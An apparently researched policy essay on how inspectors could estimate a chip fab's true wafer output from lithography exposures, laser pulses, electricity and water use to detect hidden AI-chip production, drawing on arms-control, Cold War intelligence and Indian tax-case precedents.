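# Estimating a chip fab's output from tool use, electricity, water and chemicals

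## How a fab makes chips and how it could hide some of them

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Its owner ordinarily chooses what to tell customers and shareholders about its output. If governments agreed to limit the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), inspectors would need the output figures too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that argues for halting the most advanced AI development, recommends in its *Summary* (2026) that such an agreement track chips ahead of data centres, because the chip supply chain has few suppliers and is easier to secure.

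Tracking has to begin with a count of the chips made at the fab. The obvious source is the fab's production records, but those are also what a fab hiding chips would most likely falsify. The alternative is to estimate output from physical traces, which are how often the lithography machines print, how long the other machines run, and how much electricity, water and chemicals the plant takes in. These traces all come from the same cycle of manufacturing steps, which each wafer goes through dozens of times.

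### The route of one wafer

The wafer arrives as a blank, polished silicon disc. All of today's advanced logic and memory fabs use wafers 300 mm across, according to the OECD. A deposition machine lays a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal, over the whole surface, often by letting gases react in a vacuum chamber. Another machine spins the wafer to spread a coat of photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and bakes the coat dry.

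The wafer then enters the scanner, the lithography machine that prints the pattern. The scanner projects light from a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, onto one small field at a time until it has covered the wafer. One pass of one wafer through the scanner counts as one exposure, regardless of the number of fields.

A developing liquid washes away part of the resist and leaves a stencil. Measuring machines check that the stencil is sharp and lines up with the layers beneath. If it fails, the fab can strip the resist and expose the same wafer again, which engineers call rework. If it passes, an etching machine removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Cleaning machines then take off the leftover resist and rinse the wafer in ultrapure water, which the fab purifies and supplies through its own pipes. The pattern is now in the film, and the wafer goes back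 for the next pattern. Some rounds add further steps, such as firing ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, or polishing the surface flat.

A mask layer is a pattern printed through its own photomask, and an advanced chip has dozens of them. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines. Averroes' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from a company that sells inspection software, lists more than 1,000 steps for an advanced logic chip. The figures probably differ mainly because they use different definitions of a step.

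Scanners come in two main classes. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 or 248 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer features in a single exposure. A fab without EUV can partly compensate by multi-patterning, which splits one dense pattern over two or more photomasks and exposes the wafer once through each. China's chipmakers have reason to do this. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how export controls deny them EUV machines, and how a group led by the manufacturer SMIC is acquiring and repurposing older DUV machines. Because multi-patterning adds exposures, two fabs can finish the same number of wafers with quite different numbers of exposures, and an inspector has to know the process to convert one figure into the other.

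After the last layer is added, the wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies, each covering the area of one chip. Electrical probes test the dies on the wafer, a saw cuts them apart, and the good dies go on to packaging and a final test, often in another building or country. The share of dies that work is the yield.

### Layers, wafers and working dies

"Output" can mean layers printed, wafers finished or working dies, and a fab can report one of these truthfully while lying about another. As an example, a hypothetical fab declares 50,000 finished wafers a month. It prints 80 mask layers on each wafer, 20 with EUV light and 60 with DUV. Inspectors suspect that it also makes 2,000 undeclared wafers a month, equal to 4% of the declared figure.

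| Per month | Declared | Suspected extra |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers finished | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Exposures, at least | 4,000,000 | 160,000 |
| of which EUV | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |
| of which DUV | 3,000,000 | 120,000 |

The exposure figures are minimums because rework adds exposures, as do the non-product wafers a fab runs for testing, calibration or development. Both are legitimate, but a dishonest operator could report exposures of hidden wafers as either one.

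Printed layers are the easiest output to measure, because a scanner's passes can be counted directly. An agreement on AI chips concerns working dies, which are the hardest to infer from meter readings. Finished wafers fall in between. Estimating finished wafers from printed layers requires the number of layers per wafer and an allowance for rework and tests. Estimating working dies from finished wafers requires the die size and the yield, and the yield can't be determined by monitoring the scanners, power supply or drains.

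### What 2,000 wafers would be worth

Suppose the hidden wafers all carry large AI dies of 814 mm², the size of the processor die in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022 and that policy papers still use as a unit of account. The area of a 300 mm wafer divided by 814 mm² comes to almost 87. But rectangles do not tile a circle, and the incomplete ones around the rim are waste. A common approximation for the number of whole dies, with *d* for the wafer's diameter and *A* for the area of the die, is

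N ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

which here gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies per wafer. At an assumed yield of 60%, about 38 of them work. Two thousand wafers then give 2,000 × 63 × 0.6 = 75,600 working dies, or roughly 75,000 a month.

Yield is the uncertain number in that calculation. Fabs keep their yields secret, and designers build in spare circuits so that a die with a few flaws can still be sold. The hidden run would give about 50,000 dies at a 40% yield and about 100,000 at 80%. If each accelerator joined two such dies in one package, there would be half as many finished products, but neither this nor the yield changes the estimate's order of magnitude.

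*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The model fab's hidden production of some 900,000 dies a year would equal about 4.5% of that stock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside monitored sites. According to the paper, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned size. One month's hidden dies, made into chips and running at the same efficiency, would need less than four hours. In practice, a cluster that large would lose some efficiency and might take somewhat longer.

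The chips might also be hard to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellite surveillance can reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but might miss smaller ones. Eight sites slightly below that size would hold a month's hidden production.

Before the dies can be used to train AI models, they need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, and advanced packaging, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates. Anyone hiding chips would have to hide these steps too, so inspectors could also look for evidence there. Hiding them would be easier for a state with its own memory and packaging plants than for a company that must buy from TSMC.

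A fab could also hide dies while declaring every wafer. If 10,000 of its declared wafers carry the large AI die and it reports a 50% yield when the true yield is 60%, it gains 63,000 unreported dies a month, nearly as many as the 2,000 secret wafers would bring. Its exposures and water use would still match the declaration. They would also match if the fab declared phone processors but printed AI chips on the same number of wafers. Physical metering helps estimate the number of wafers, but checking what is printed on them and how many dies pass the test requires inspecting the product.

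### A known fab with a false count

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sorts secret production into three cases. A state could build a fab that nobody knows about. It could install undeclared machines in a declared fab. Or it could declare the fab and all its machines but under-report what they make.

The first two look hard at present. According to the OECD, industry datasets already list the world's fabs with their location, volume and technical capabilities. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab cannot now produce frontier AI chips, because a fab of the necessary size and complexity could not feasibly be built unseen. There are also few EUV scanners. ASML, the Dutch company that is their only maker, counts 314 in operation worldwide in a document that Asia Times quotes. The company says that it can automatically detect any interruption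 or loss of connection in those machines, and that customers cannot relocate one without its involvement. This covers only EUV machines, but every wafer in the model fab has to pass through one 20 times.

Nuclear inspectors have mostly had trouble with undeclared facilities, which they repeatedly failed to detect. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under comprehensive safeguards. Chipmaking is so concentrated that a secret fab is less likely than hidden production at a declared one. The operator of the model fab can run extra wafers through machines that inspectors have already counted, and leave those wafers out of the records or enter them as tests or scrap.

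Getting the hidden chips out of the plant would not take much effort either. Fabs move wafers in boxes of 25, so the hidden run fills 80 boxes a month, fewer than three a day. The working dies cut from those wafers weigh about 110 kg. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving a declared plant, but only those large enough to carry a relevant missile. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for watching chip production. A missile is much easier to spot at a gate than a box that one person can lift, which is a reason to count production inside the plant as well.

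### What the proposals ask for

To address under-reporting, Baker outlines a scheme in which inspectors would monitor production levels with instruments on the chip-making machines or on the power systems, track the fab's purchases of materials, and continuously monitor what passes through its gates. He offers this to illustrate what inspectors could do with methods that mostly have precedents in arms control, and he expressly does not recommend it as policy. He gives the idea of metering a fab one line and does not explain how to convert an instrument's reading into a number of wafers, or how large the error would be.

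How much that omission matters depends on the rule inspectors have to enforce, and some rules need only rough measurements. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists electricity monitoring and satellite imagery as ways to confirm that a fab has shut down. A working fab draws so much power that even a crude reading should be enough to tell it from an idle one. Under Plan A, a proposal discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, tradable production caps or redesigned chips would be considered if output of consumer hardware seemed on course to roughly double. An estimate that is wrong by a fifth could still give warning of a doubling. At the model fab, though, the same error would be 10,000 wafers a month, five times the quantity inspectors are looking for.

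*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes on-site inspections to determine how many chips a fab produces. It suggests that inspectors might use the fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on its capacity. If the model fab's scanners could handle 56,000 wafers a month, that limit would be correct but would leave room for three times the 2,000 hidden wafers. A tighter limit has to be based on what the machines did, which requires a separate argument linking meter readings to the number of wafers made.

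In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors use cameras, interviews and inventory audits to check that fabs have the capacity they claim and do no unauthorised production. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. The rating covers whether a state could put the measure in place and doesn't include an estimate of how large a discrepancy inspectors would notice.

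The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted a year later has a separate article on production monitoring. Monitoring runs from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reach a declared data centre. A governing council may cap total annual production, and production stops where tracking is not feasible. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex to be written later.

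Work from 2026 has not filled the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that three call for fab inspections, six for tracking chip production and two for production caps. Their tables record whether a proposal includes each measure, but not how precise the measure is. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) covers the fab in more detail than most work, but it addresses whether a chip's hardware has kept its integrity from design through manufacture. A fab could make too many chips even if every one of them passed that test.

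Baker, Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and the draft treaty all propose watching fabs, but none gives a figure for how close a metered count would come to the true one. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give one either in their discussion of new production.

Researchers have given more thought to metering data centres than to metering fabs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe power meters and other sensors that would help account for the computing done in data centres, but warn that the approach still has unsolved technical problems. The schemes in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also focus on data-centre computing. Wasil and colleagues think that coarse energy monitoring of data centres may catch only large violations.

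Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless regard the tracking of new chips as technically sufficient today, because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and suppliers exist and governments could halt production in the worst case. The small number of sites makes it much easier to decide where to send inspectors, but it does not help them tell 50,000 wafers from 52,000 once they are there. Halting production would still leave the required accuracy unsettled, because the draft treaty allows production to resume once the monitoring is "acceptable". Somebody would have to decide whether a meter with a 5% error qualifies, even though that error is larger than the entire hidden run at the model fab.

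## What makes an estimate independent, and what makes it a bound

A meter in a fab records exposures, kilowatt-hours or litres, so inspectors need an argument to get from its reading to a number of wafers. The argument has the same form for every meter and rests on four premises:

1. Every finished wafer must consume some of the metered quantity.
2. All consumption of that quantity passes a meter.
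3. Inspectors know the consumption floor, which is the least that one finished wafer can require.
4. The readings are true.

If all four hold, the finished wafers have together consumed at least their number times the floor, and the meters have recorded all of it. Output N therefore has a limit:

N ≤ M / f

where M is the metered consumption and f is the floor per wafer. The fab also uses some of the quantity on other things, such as rework and test wafers. That raises M and makes the limit looser, but the limit stays true. The fab's declared output appears nowhere in the formula, so false production records cannot change the result.

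Suppose the model fab's scanners make 4.2 million exposures in a month and each wafer needs at least 80. The fab can have finished at most 52,500 wafers. It declared 50,000, so it could have made up to 2,500 more, including the suspected 2,000, but the exposure count doesn't show that it did. An honest fab that uses 200,000 exposures for rework and tests would have the same count as a dishonest one that uses 160,000 for hidden wafers and 40,000 for rework and tests.

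Suppose that four of the chip's patterns each take two DUV exposures, but the fab's engineers have learned to print each pattern with a single EUV exposure. The true floor is then 76, and the limit rises to about 55,260 wafers. This 5% error in the floor more than doubles the number of wafers the fab could hide, because that number is a small difference between two large ones.

### How each premise can fail

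The first premise fails if the fab can make wafers without using the metered step. Inspectors might count only EUV exposures, with a floor of 20 per wafer. But if the fab can print the same patterns by DUV multi-patterning, it can finish a wafer with no EUV exposures, so the true floor is zero and the formula gives no upper limit on output.

The second premise could fail if just one scanner were missing from the inspectors' network, because the hidden run needs less than 4% of the fab's exposures. The obvious check for electricity or water is to compare a main meter with the sum of the meters downstream. Even fabs with no apparent motive to hide anything have struggled to make the two agree. For its *Worldwide Fab Energy Survey Report* (1999), the industry research consortium International SEMATECH asked 14 fabs for the total cooling their central plants produced and, separately, for the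 cooling each system received. The parts added up to a median of only 62% of the total. The survey team attributed the gap to the difficulty of separating the loads in fabs with few permanent meters. An inspector who found such a gap could not tell whether it came from poor measurement or an unmetered production line, so it is safer to rely on the main meter, provided that no supply bypasses it.

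The third premise failed in the Cold War, when American analysts tried to estimate how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making. Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how a CIA colleague worked out the power supply to the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, starting from a censored magazine photograph of a control room. In 1959 he put it at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. Aerial photographs later showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high. Lowenhaupt says a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it consumes, but this is true only while the plant's technology stays the same, and analysts can use it only if they know the proportion.

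According to Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the Soviet plants by 1965, but its estimates of their efficiency, and so of their output, remained very uncertain. It also missed a change from gaseous diffusion, which takes a great deal of electricity, to centrifuges, which take far less. A pilot centrifuge plant started up in 1957 at the same site whose power supply the CIA was estimating. A full industrial centrifuge plant was running there by 1964, the year in which an American estimate judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely.

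The first industrial centrifuges stood inside one of the old diffusion buildings, according to Bukharin's *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (2004). By the time the Soviet complex stopped using diffusion altogether, around 1990, its electricity use had fallen tenfold while its capacity had grown two to three times, so it used 20 to 30 times less electricity per unit of capacity. Dividing the power supply by the electricity that diffusion needed per unit would have given a "maximum" far below the real output. Nothing suggests that a fab could cut its exposures per wafer so drastically, but its engineers are always looking for savings, and inspectors would have to revise their figure for the minimum exposures per wafer whenever the process changed.

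Inspectors cannot tell from the arithmetic that the fourth premise has failed. A counter that misses 4% of exposures shows 4.2 million when the scanners have made 4.375 million. Inspectors then calculate a limit of 52,500, although the fab could have finished almost 54,700. In the SEMATECH survey, most of the data were unaudited, and the survey team did not know whether the fabs had set up their meters properly. Arms inspectors take more care. Baker lists tamper-indicating devices on the instruments, authentication of the data, and tests against reference materials.

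### Upper bounds, lower bounds and best estimates

An upper bound is the largest output consistent with the meter readings. If it is close to the declared output, inspectors can clear the fab, but an upper bound can't show that the fab cheated. To show that, inspectors need a lower bound, the smallest output consistent with the readings, that exceeds the declared output.

To set a lower bound, inspectors must instead know the most that a wafer can consume and the most that the fab can have used for everything else. Suppose they are sure that rework and tests took no more than 100,000 of the 4.2 million exposures, and that no wafer takes more than 80. The fab must then have finished at least 4.1 million / 80 = 51,250 wafers, which is 1,250 more than it declared. If wafers might take 82 exposures, the lower bound drops to 50,000, which no longer contradicts the declaration. Maximum consumption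 is harder to establish than minimum consumption, because a fab can always say that it was more wasteful than inspectors assumed.

A best estimate is the output that inspectors think most likely, and it uses typical figures in place of extreme ones. For electricity and water, it also has to allow for the fixed load, which continues when no wafers are moving:

output = (reading − fixed load) / consumption per wafer

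Suppose a meter reads 100 units in a month, the fab reports a fixed load of 60 units, and every 1,000 wafers add 0.8 units. The best estimate is 50,000 wafers. But if the true fixed load is 58.4 units, the same reading means 52,000 wafers, so the fab could hide the extra 2,000 wafers by overstating its fixed load by less than 3%. To get an upper bound, inspectors have to use the lowest fixed load and the lowest consumption per wafer that they can't rule out. If they can't rule out a fixed load of zero, the bound is 125,000 wafers, which is too high to be useful.

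Indian tax officers have spent years trying to infer hidden steel production from electricity bills, and have run into trouble by treating upper bounds as estimates. One study they relied on gave 815 to 1,046 kilowatt-hours for a tonne of steel ingot made from sponge iron. But a survey of 42 furnaces, cited in a case before CESTAT, India's appeal tribunal for customs and excise, found that 19 of them used more than 1,500. Dividing the electricity used by one of those 19 by 1,046 overstates its output by at least 43%. The result could be a sound, if very loose, upper bound, but it is far too high to use as an estimate of the steel on which the owner owes tax.

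### Whose meter, whose figure, whose interpretation

An estimate is independent only if the inspectors own the meter and don't rely on the fab's word for the consumption per wafer or the interpretation of the readings. Interpretation here means deciding which exposures were tests and how much of a load is fixed. People tend to call an estimate independent when the inspectors own the meter, even if the other two inputs come from the fab.

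Nuclear inspectors have worked out in detail what a sensor needs to be independent, because they often share equipment with the operators they are checking. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The sensor and its cables sit inside sealed enclosures that show signs of tampering, the operator cannot open them unless the agency is present, and the two sides agree beforehand on how to calibrate the equipment. The agency may look at data from an operator's own untrusted instruments, but only to check whether they are consistent with the other data.

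Another of their rules is that the agency should not share readings until the operator has made its declaration. Every measurement has some error, and an operator who sees the reading first can adjust the declaration to exploit that error. The same rule would suit a fab, and it should cover declared consumption per wafer as well as the number of wafers.

Suppose an inspector has her own counter on every scanner, and it never makes a mistake. The fab finishes 52,000 wafers with 80 exposures each and has no rework or tests, so her counter reads 4,160,000. She asks the fab's engineers how many exposures a wafer takes, and they say the average across their products is 83.2. She divides and gets 50,000 wafers, exactly the declared output. Even with a perfect counter, she misses 2,000 wafers, about 4% of production, because the engineers overstated the exposures per wafer by 4%.

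It is still worth asking the fab for its figures. Baker points out that compulsory self-reports help even when they are false, because a deceptive state has to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. If the engineers must commit in advance to 83.2 exposures per wafer, following one wafer from start to finish may be enough to cast doubt on that figure, or on the list of products behind the average. The figure also has to hold when output changes. If declared production falls to 40,000 wafers while the hidden run stays at 2,000, the scanners make 3,360,000 exposures, or 84 per declared wafer. The fab would have to cut its hidden run to 1,600 to keep the ratio at 83.2. A careful operator could do that, so a steady ratio doesn't prove that the fab is honest.

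### Learning the consumption per wafer

An estimate isn't independent if its figure for consumption per wafer is the slope of the fab's past meter readings plotted against its declared output. If the fab hid 4% of its output in each of those months, the slope is 4% too steep, and the formula returns the declared output every time.

Borrowing the figure from other fabs avoids that problem, but fabs differ too much for the borrowed figure to be reliable. International SEMATECH divided each fab's electricity use by the wafer area it processed and by its average number of mask layers, which should have removed the most obvious differences. The results still ranged from 0.286 to 0.637 kilowatt-hours per square inch per layer, a factor of 2.2. For the production machines alone, the factor was about four. These were 1990s fabs that processed smaller wafers, so the values are out of date, but there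 is no obvious reason to expect today's fabs to be more alike.

An inspector who wanted to be safe might use the lowest of the 14 figures. A fab with average consumption that made 50,000 wafers would then get an upper limit of about 68,700. The lowest figure would still not be a proven minimum, because the sample covered under 1% of the world's fabs and a fab outside it could use less. American analysts had a related difficulty with Soviet atomic plants. *Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA article, recalls that photographs of the plants took months to interpret and that Soviet engineers, unable to copy American plants, had designed their own.

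In CESTAT's *Barijoriwala Rolling Mills Pvt. Ltd. vs. CCE, Jaipur-I* (2017), Indian tax officers had also borrowed a figure from another plant. They took 102 units of electricity per tonne from an automatic mill that made about 120 tonnes a day and applied it to a mill that made 12 to 15. Another mill in the same investigation had recorded 232 units per tonne, so the borrowed figure implied that it had made more than twice what it declared. A technical study had put the normal figure for such mills at 215. The tribunal threw out the tax demand and repeated an earlier finding that the only reliable method was an experiment in the plant concerned.

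For a fab, such an experiment is a calibration run, in which inspectors count a batch of wafers themselves and measure what it consumes. A steel case, CESTAT's *Manoj Maheshwari versus Commissioner of Central Excise*, suggests how much this can help. The tax authorities used general norms of 760 to 1,046 units of electricity per tonne to allege that a plant had hidden between 1,138 and 5,786 tonnes. Officers had also tested the plant itself and measured 1,088 units per tonne, against about 1,150 in the plant's records. At the tested rate, the same electricity implies only about 640 hidden tonnes, or 5.7% of declared output.

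Even that remainder may be noise. CESTAT's *Reema Gases Pvt. Ltd. versus Commissioner of CGST & Central Excise, Kolkata-VII* (2025) quotes an earlier ruling that a furnace's consumption varies from one melt to the next, even on the same day. The tribunal would accept electricity use only as support for other evidence. Inspectors deciding where to look more closely could act on weaker evidence, but the hidden run at the model fab is smaller than a 5.7% discrepancy that might be noise.

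A calibration run is also weak evidence because the fab knows it is being watched. The fab gains by consuming more than it needs to, because an inflated figure per wafer makes every later limit on its output too low. Short notice and random selection, both on Baker's list of arms-control methods, would make this harder. Wasil and colleagues suggest sampling chips midway through production to check their hardware, and the same access would let inspectors pick wafers that the fab had not prepared. Still, watching wafers being made can only lower the estimate of the floor. If inspectors see one wafer finished with 78 exposures, they know the floor is no higher than 78, but they could watch a thousand wafers take 80 each without ruling out 76.

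Inspectors can estimate the floor without exceeding it by working out what the process physically requires. They could cut open a finished chip, examine it under an electron microscope and count the patterns, each of which needs at least one exposure. Some patterns leave little trace, so the count may be too low, but that only loosens the limit on output. The method works much better for exposures than for electricity, for which no comparable count exists. Inspectors can't use the machines' power ratings instead, because SEMATECH found that real consumption was far lower than the manufacturers' design figures. Dividing the fab's electricity use by a figure that is too high gives an output limit that is too low, which the fab could exceed without anyone noticing.

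If the microscope shows 76 patterns and every witnessed wafer took 80 exposures, the true minimum number of exposures per wafer is between 76 and 80. Inspectors can then defend only the looser upper limit of 55,260 wafers. To lower the limit to 52,500, they would have to show that the fab cannot do without the other four exposures.

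## Counting lithography exposures

Of all the tools in a fab, the scanner comes closest to counting wafers. Every mask layer requires a pass through a scanner, and a fab can't reduce the number of passes by insulating its pipes or replacing its pumps. Inspectors still have to choose whether to track wafers loaded, fields exposed, light pulses fired or energy delivered. The ratios between these counts change when engineers change the settings, and inspectors relying on some of them could miss the model fab's 2,000 hidden wafers even if every counter worked perfectly.

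### How a scanner prints a wafer

A robot sets the coated wafer on a moving table, and the scanner measures the wafer's height and finds the alignment marks. The scanner then exposes one rectangular field after another. The largest standard field is 26 by 33 mm, so it holds only one AI die of 814 mm². About 96 such fields cover a 300 mm wafer, including incomplete fields around the rim, which fabs often print to keep later etching and polishing even. Only about 63 of the 96 give a whole die.

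At any moment, the scanner lights only a narrow strip of the field, called the slit. The photomask and the wafer move in opposite directions while the slit sweeps over the pattern. In a DUV scanner, the light comes from a pulsed laser, usually made by Cymer, which now belongs to ASML. According to Cymer's 2012 annual report (*Form 10-K*), a short electrical charge makes atoms of two gases pair up for a few nanoseconds, and the pairs give off a pulse of ultraviolet light as they separate. The lasers repeat this between 1,000 and 6,000 times a second.

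The number of pulses in one exposure is therefore

P = n × f × (L + s) / v

where *n* is the number of fields, *f* the pulse rate, *L* the length of a field, *s* the height of the slit and *v* the speed at which the wafer moves. The slit height comes in because the strip of light has to travel right off the end of the field.

Cymer lists a pulse rate of 6,000 a second for the XLR 600ix, its light source for immersion scanners, which print the finest DUV patterns through a film of water. Plausible values for a fast machine are a slit 7 mm high and a wafer speed of 800 mm a second. The wafer then travels 40 mm per field, which takes 0.05 seconds and 300 pulses, so one exposure of 96 fields takes 28,800 pulses. If all 60 DUV layers at the model fab were exposed this way, a finished wafer would need 1.73 million pulses. The declared wafers would need 86.4 billion pulses a month and the hidden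 ones another 3.5 billion.

A real fab prints its less demanding layers on older or cheaper scanners. Two of the light sources in Cymer's 2012 list fire 4,000 pulses a second, and at the same speed they would use only 19,200 pulses per exposure. So the pulse total depends on both the number of layers and which machine printed each one.

### What a change of dose does to each count

Dose is the light energy that each square centimetre of photoresist receives. It equals the pulse energy reaching the wafer, times the pulse rate, divided by the area the slit sweeps each second. At a scan speed of 800 mm a second and a field width of 26 mm, the slit sweeps 208 cm² a second. A dose of 30 millijoules per cm² then requires about 6 watts at the wafer, a tenth of the laser's 60-watt output.

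Engineers can raise the dose by slowing the scan, which takes more pulses, or by making each pulse stronger. In its first-quarter report, Cymer (2009) advertised the XLR 600ix laser as adjustable from 60 to 90 watts. At 6,000 pulses a second, that is 10 to 15 millijoules per pulse, so a fab could increase the dose by half without firing more pulses.

| Change at the scanner | Exposures | Fields | Pulses | Energy at the wafer |
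|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more dose, from stronger pulses | same | same | same | +10% |
| 10% more dose, from a slower scan | same | same | +10% | +10% |
| More sensitive resist, with pulses 10% weaker | same | same | same | −10% |
| Each field split into two of half the length | same | +100% | +18% | same |

A fab can therefore easily defeat a pulse count without tampering with the counter. If the model fab moves its wafers at 832 mm a second instead of 800 and makes each pulse 4% stronger, each wafer gets the right dose from about 4% fewer pulses. The fab can then print 52,000 wafers with the pulses that 50,000 used to take. Measuring the total energy of the pulses would detect this change, but it would miss a switch to a resist that needs 4% less light.

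Lasers also fire with no wafer in the beam, for instance to calibrate the dose or to settle after a change of gas. The 3.5 billion pulses for the hidden run would take 160 hours at 6,000 a second. Spread over 25 DUV scanners, that is less than 13 minutes a day each, which an operator could pass off as calibration.

Exposures are a better basis for the count because none of the changes in the table affects them. Inspectors should count each pairing of a wafer with a mask as one exposure. A scanner can print two photomasks into the same coat of resist without unloading the wafer, so a counter at the loading door would record one exposure when there were two. Pulses and energy remain useful as a check, because inspectors would need an explanation if a laser fired far more often than its scanner's exposures required.

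### The same calculation for EUV

An EUV source works differently. As Cymer describes it, a carbon dioxide laser strikes small droplets of tin and heats them until they emit EUV light, which a mirror collects and sends into the scanner. Power is scarce in such a machine because its mirrors absorb most of the light. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2009 names the two quantities that determine how much source power a scanner needs, the sensitivity of the resist and the share of light that the optics transmit. The same two give the time for which the source must fire during one exposure:

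time = dose × exposed area / (source power × share transmitted)

The 96 fields cover 824 cm², slightly more than the wafer because some hang over its edge. At an assumed dose of 40 millijoules per cm², the resist must receive 33 joules per layer. If the source delivers 250 watts and 1% of that reaches the wafer, exposing one layer takes about 13 seconds of light. At 50,000 droplets a second, that is 660,000 pulses per layer, or 13 million for the 20 EUV layers.

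These are round numbers for illustration, and each could easily be wrong by a large factor. Raising the dose to 60 millijoules increases the number of pulses by half. A source with twice the power and the same pulse rate needs half as many. DUV scanners often have laser power to spare, but EUV sources tend to run near their limit, so a higher EUV dose generally means a slower scan and more pulses. Two fabs could print identical chips with exactly 20 EUV exposures per wafer, while one used twice as many EUV pulses as the other.

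### Cymer's contracts by the pulse

Chipmakers have been paying for lithography by the pulse since 2007, when Cymer introduced a service contract called OnPulse. The contract was priced this way because parts of the light source wear out with use. According to Cymer's 2009 *Form 10-K*, a light source in production needs up to four new discharge chambers a year, depending on how heavily the fab uses it, and its optics deteriorate with exposure to DUV light. Customers without a contract bought parts as they needed them. Under OnPulse, Cymer supplied parts and engineers, monitored the light sources in real time, and promised running costs that "scale directly with pulse utilization".

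In its accounts, Cymer booked OnPulse revenue every month according to the number of pulses customers had used on the lasers under contract. The price per pulse fell from year to year, and Cymer (2009) noted in its second-quarter report that immersion pulses were worth more than others. The fee therefore tracked wafer production only to the extent that pulse use did. A fab that slowed its scans by 10% would have used about 10% more pulses for the same number of wafers.

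By the end of 2009 the contracts covered more than 1,200 light sources. Cymer (2009) reported that autumn that all ten of its largest chipmaker customers had signed. In October 2010, Cymer (2010) put its installed base at about 3,500 light sources, so the 2009 contracts covered roughly a third of them. In 2011 the company began selling customers real-time data on their lasers' performance.

Under these contracts, Cymer gained if the pulse count was too high and the chipmaker gained if it was too low. Yet Cymer's revenue from contracts and service agreements rose from $48.8 million in 2007 to $325.0 million in 2012, so large, technically expert customers evidently accepted the count as a basis for payment. This gives an inspector good evidence that continuous counting is practical in working fabs and that chipmakers will tolerate it. It is much weaker evidence that the counts are accurate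 to within 4%. Cheating would also have saved these customers only a service fee, which is worth far less than a secret supply of AI chips.

The invoices would be a poor substitute for the counters. Contract and service revenue rose by 38% in 2009 because Cymer was bringing more lasers under contract, even though chipmakers ran their lasers much less than at the 2008 peak. Revenue from replacement parts almost halved that year. Cymer said that the rise in sales to existing users in the second quarter of 2009 came partly from maintenance that fabs had put off while their machines were idle.

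Cymer's lasers are used in scanners from all three makers of DUV machines, ASML, Nikon and Canon, so one system of counters can cover fabs that buy from different suppliers. To cover every fab, inspectors would also need equivalent access to lasers from the Japanese company Gigaphoton, which was Cymer's only competitor in DUV light sources.

### Pulses in the slump of 2008 and 2009

Cymer told investors how many pulses fabs' lasers were firing, because most of its income depended on how hard fabs ran them. The financial crisis tested whether pulses follow chip output. Utilisation of the world's fabs dropped from 87.5% to 69.5% in the last quarter of 2008, according to figures from the analysts Future Horizons reported by Silicon Semiconductor (2009). Cymer reported that average pulse use had fallen to about 50% below its June 2008 peak by January 2009, and had risen 32% from that low by the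 end of March.

Pulse counts can be checked against independent data from the Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), a programme in which chipmakers reported their capacity and wafer starts to an outside data collector. Based on the capacity and utilisation published in SICAS (2009), wafer starts rose 32%, from about 1.13 million a week in the first quarter of 2009 to 1.49 million in the second, counted as 200 mm wafers. Cymer reported a rise of about 35% in pulses between the same two quarters.

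The levels of pulses and wafer starts also agree. Pulses in June 2009 were at about 78% of their June 2008 peak. Working back from there with the monthly growth rates gives averages of about 75% of the peak for the second quarter and 55% for the first. Silicon Semiconductor's *IC capacity nears 100%* (2010) reports that wafer starts in the second quarter of 2010 were 64% above the low of early 2009 and 6% below the peak of mid-2008, which is enough to express starts in the other quarters as percentages of their peak too.

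| Period | Wafer starts (second quarter of 2008 = 100) | Cymer pulses (June 2008 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2009 | 57 | 55 |
| Second quarter of 2009 | 76 | 75 |
| First quarter of 2010 | about 92 | 91, at the end of the quarter |

The last row assumes that capacity barely changed between the first and second quarters of 2010. Its pulse figure comes from Cymer (2010).

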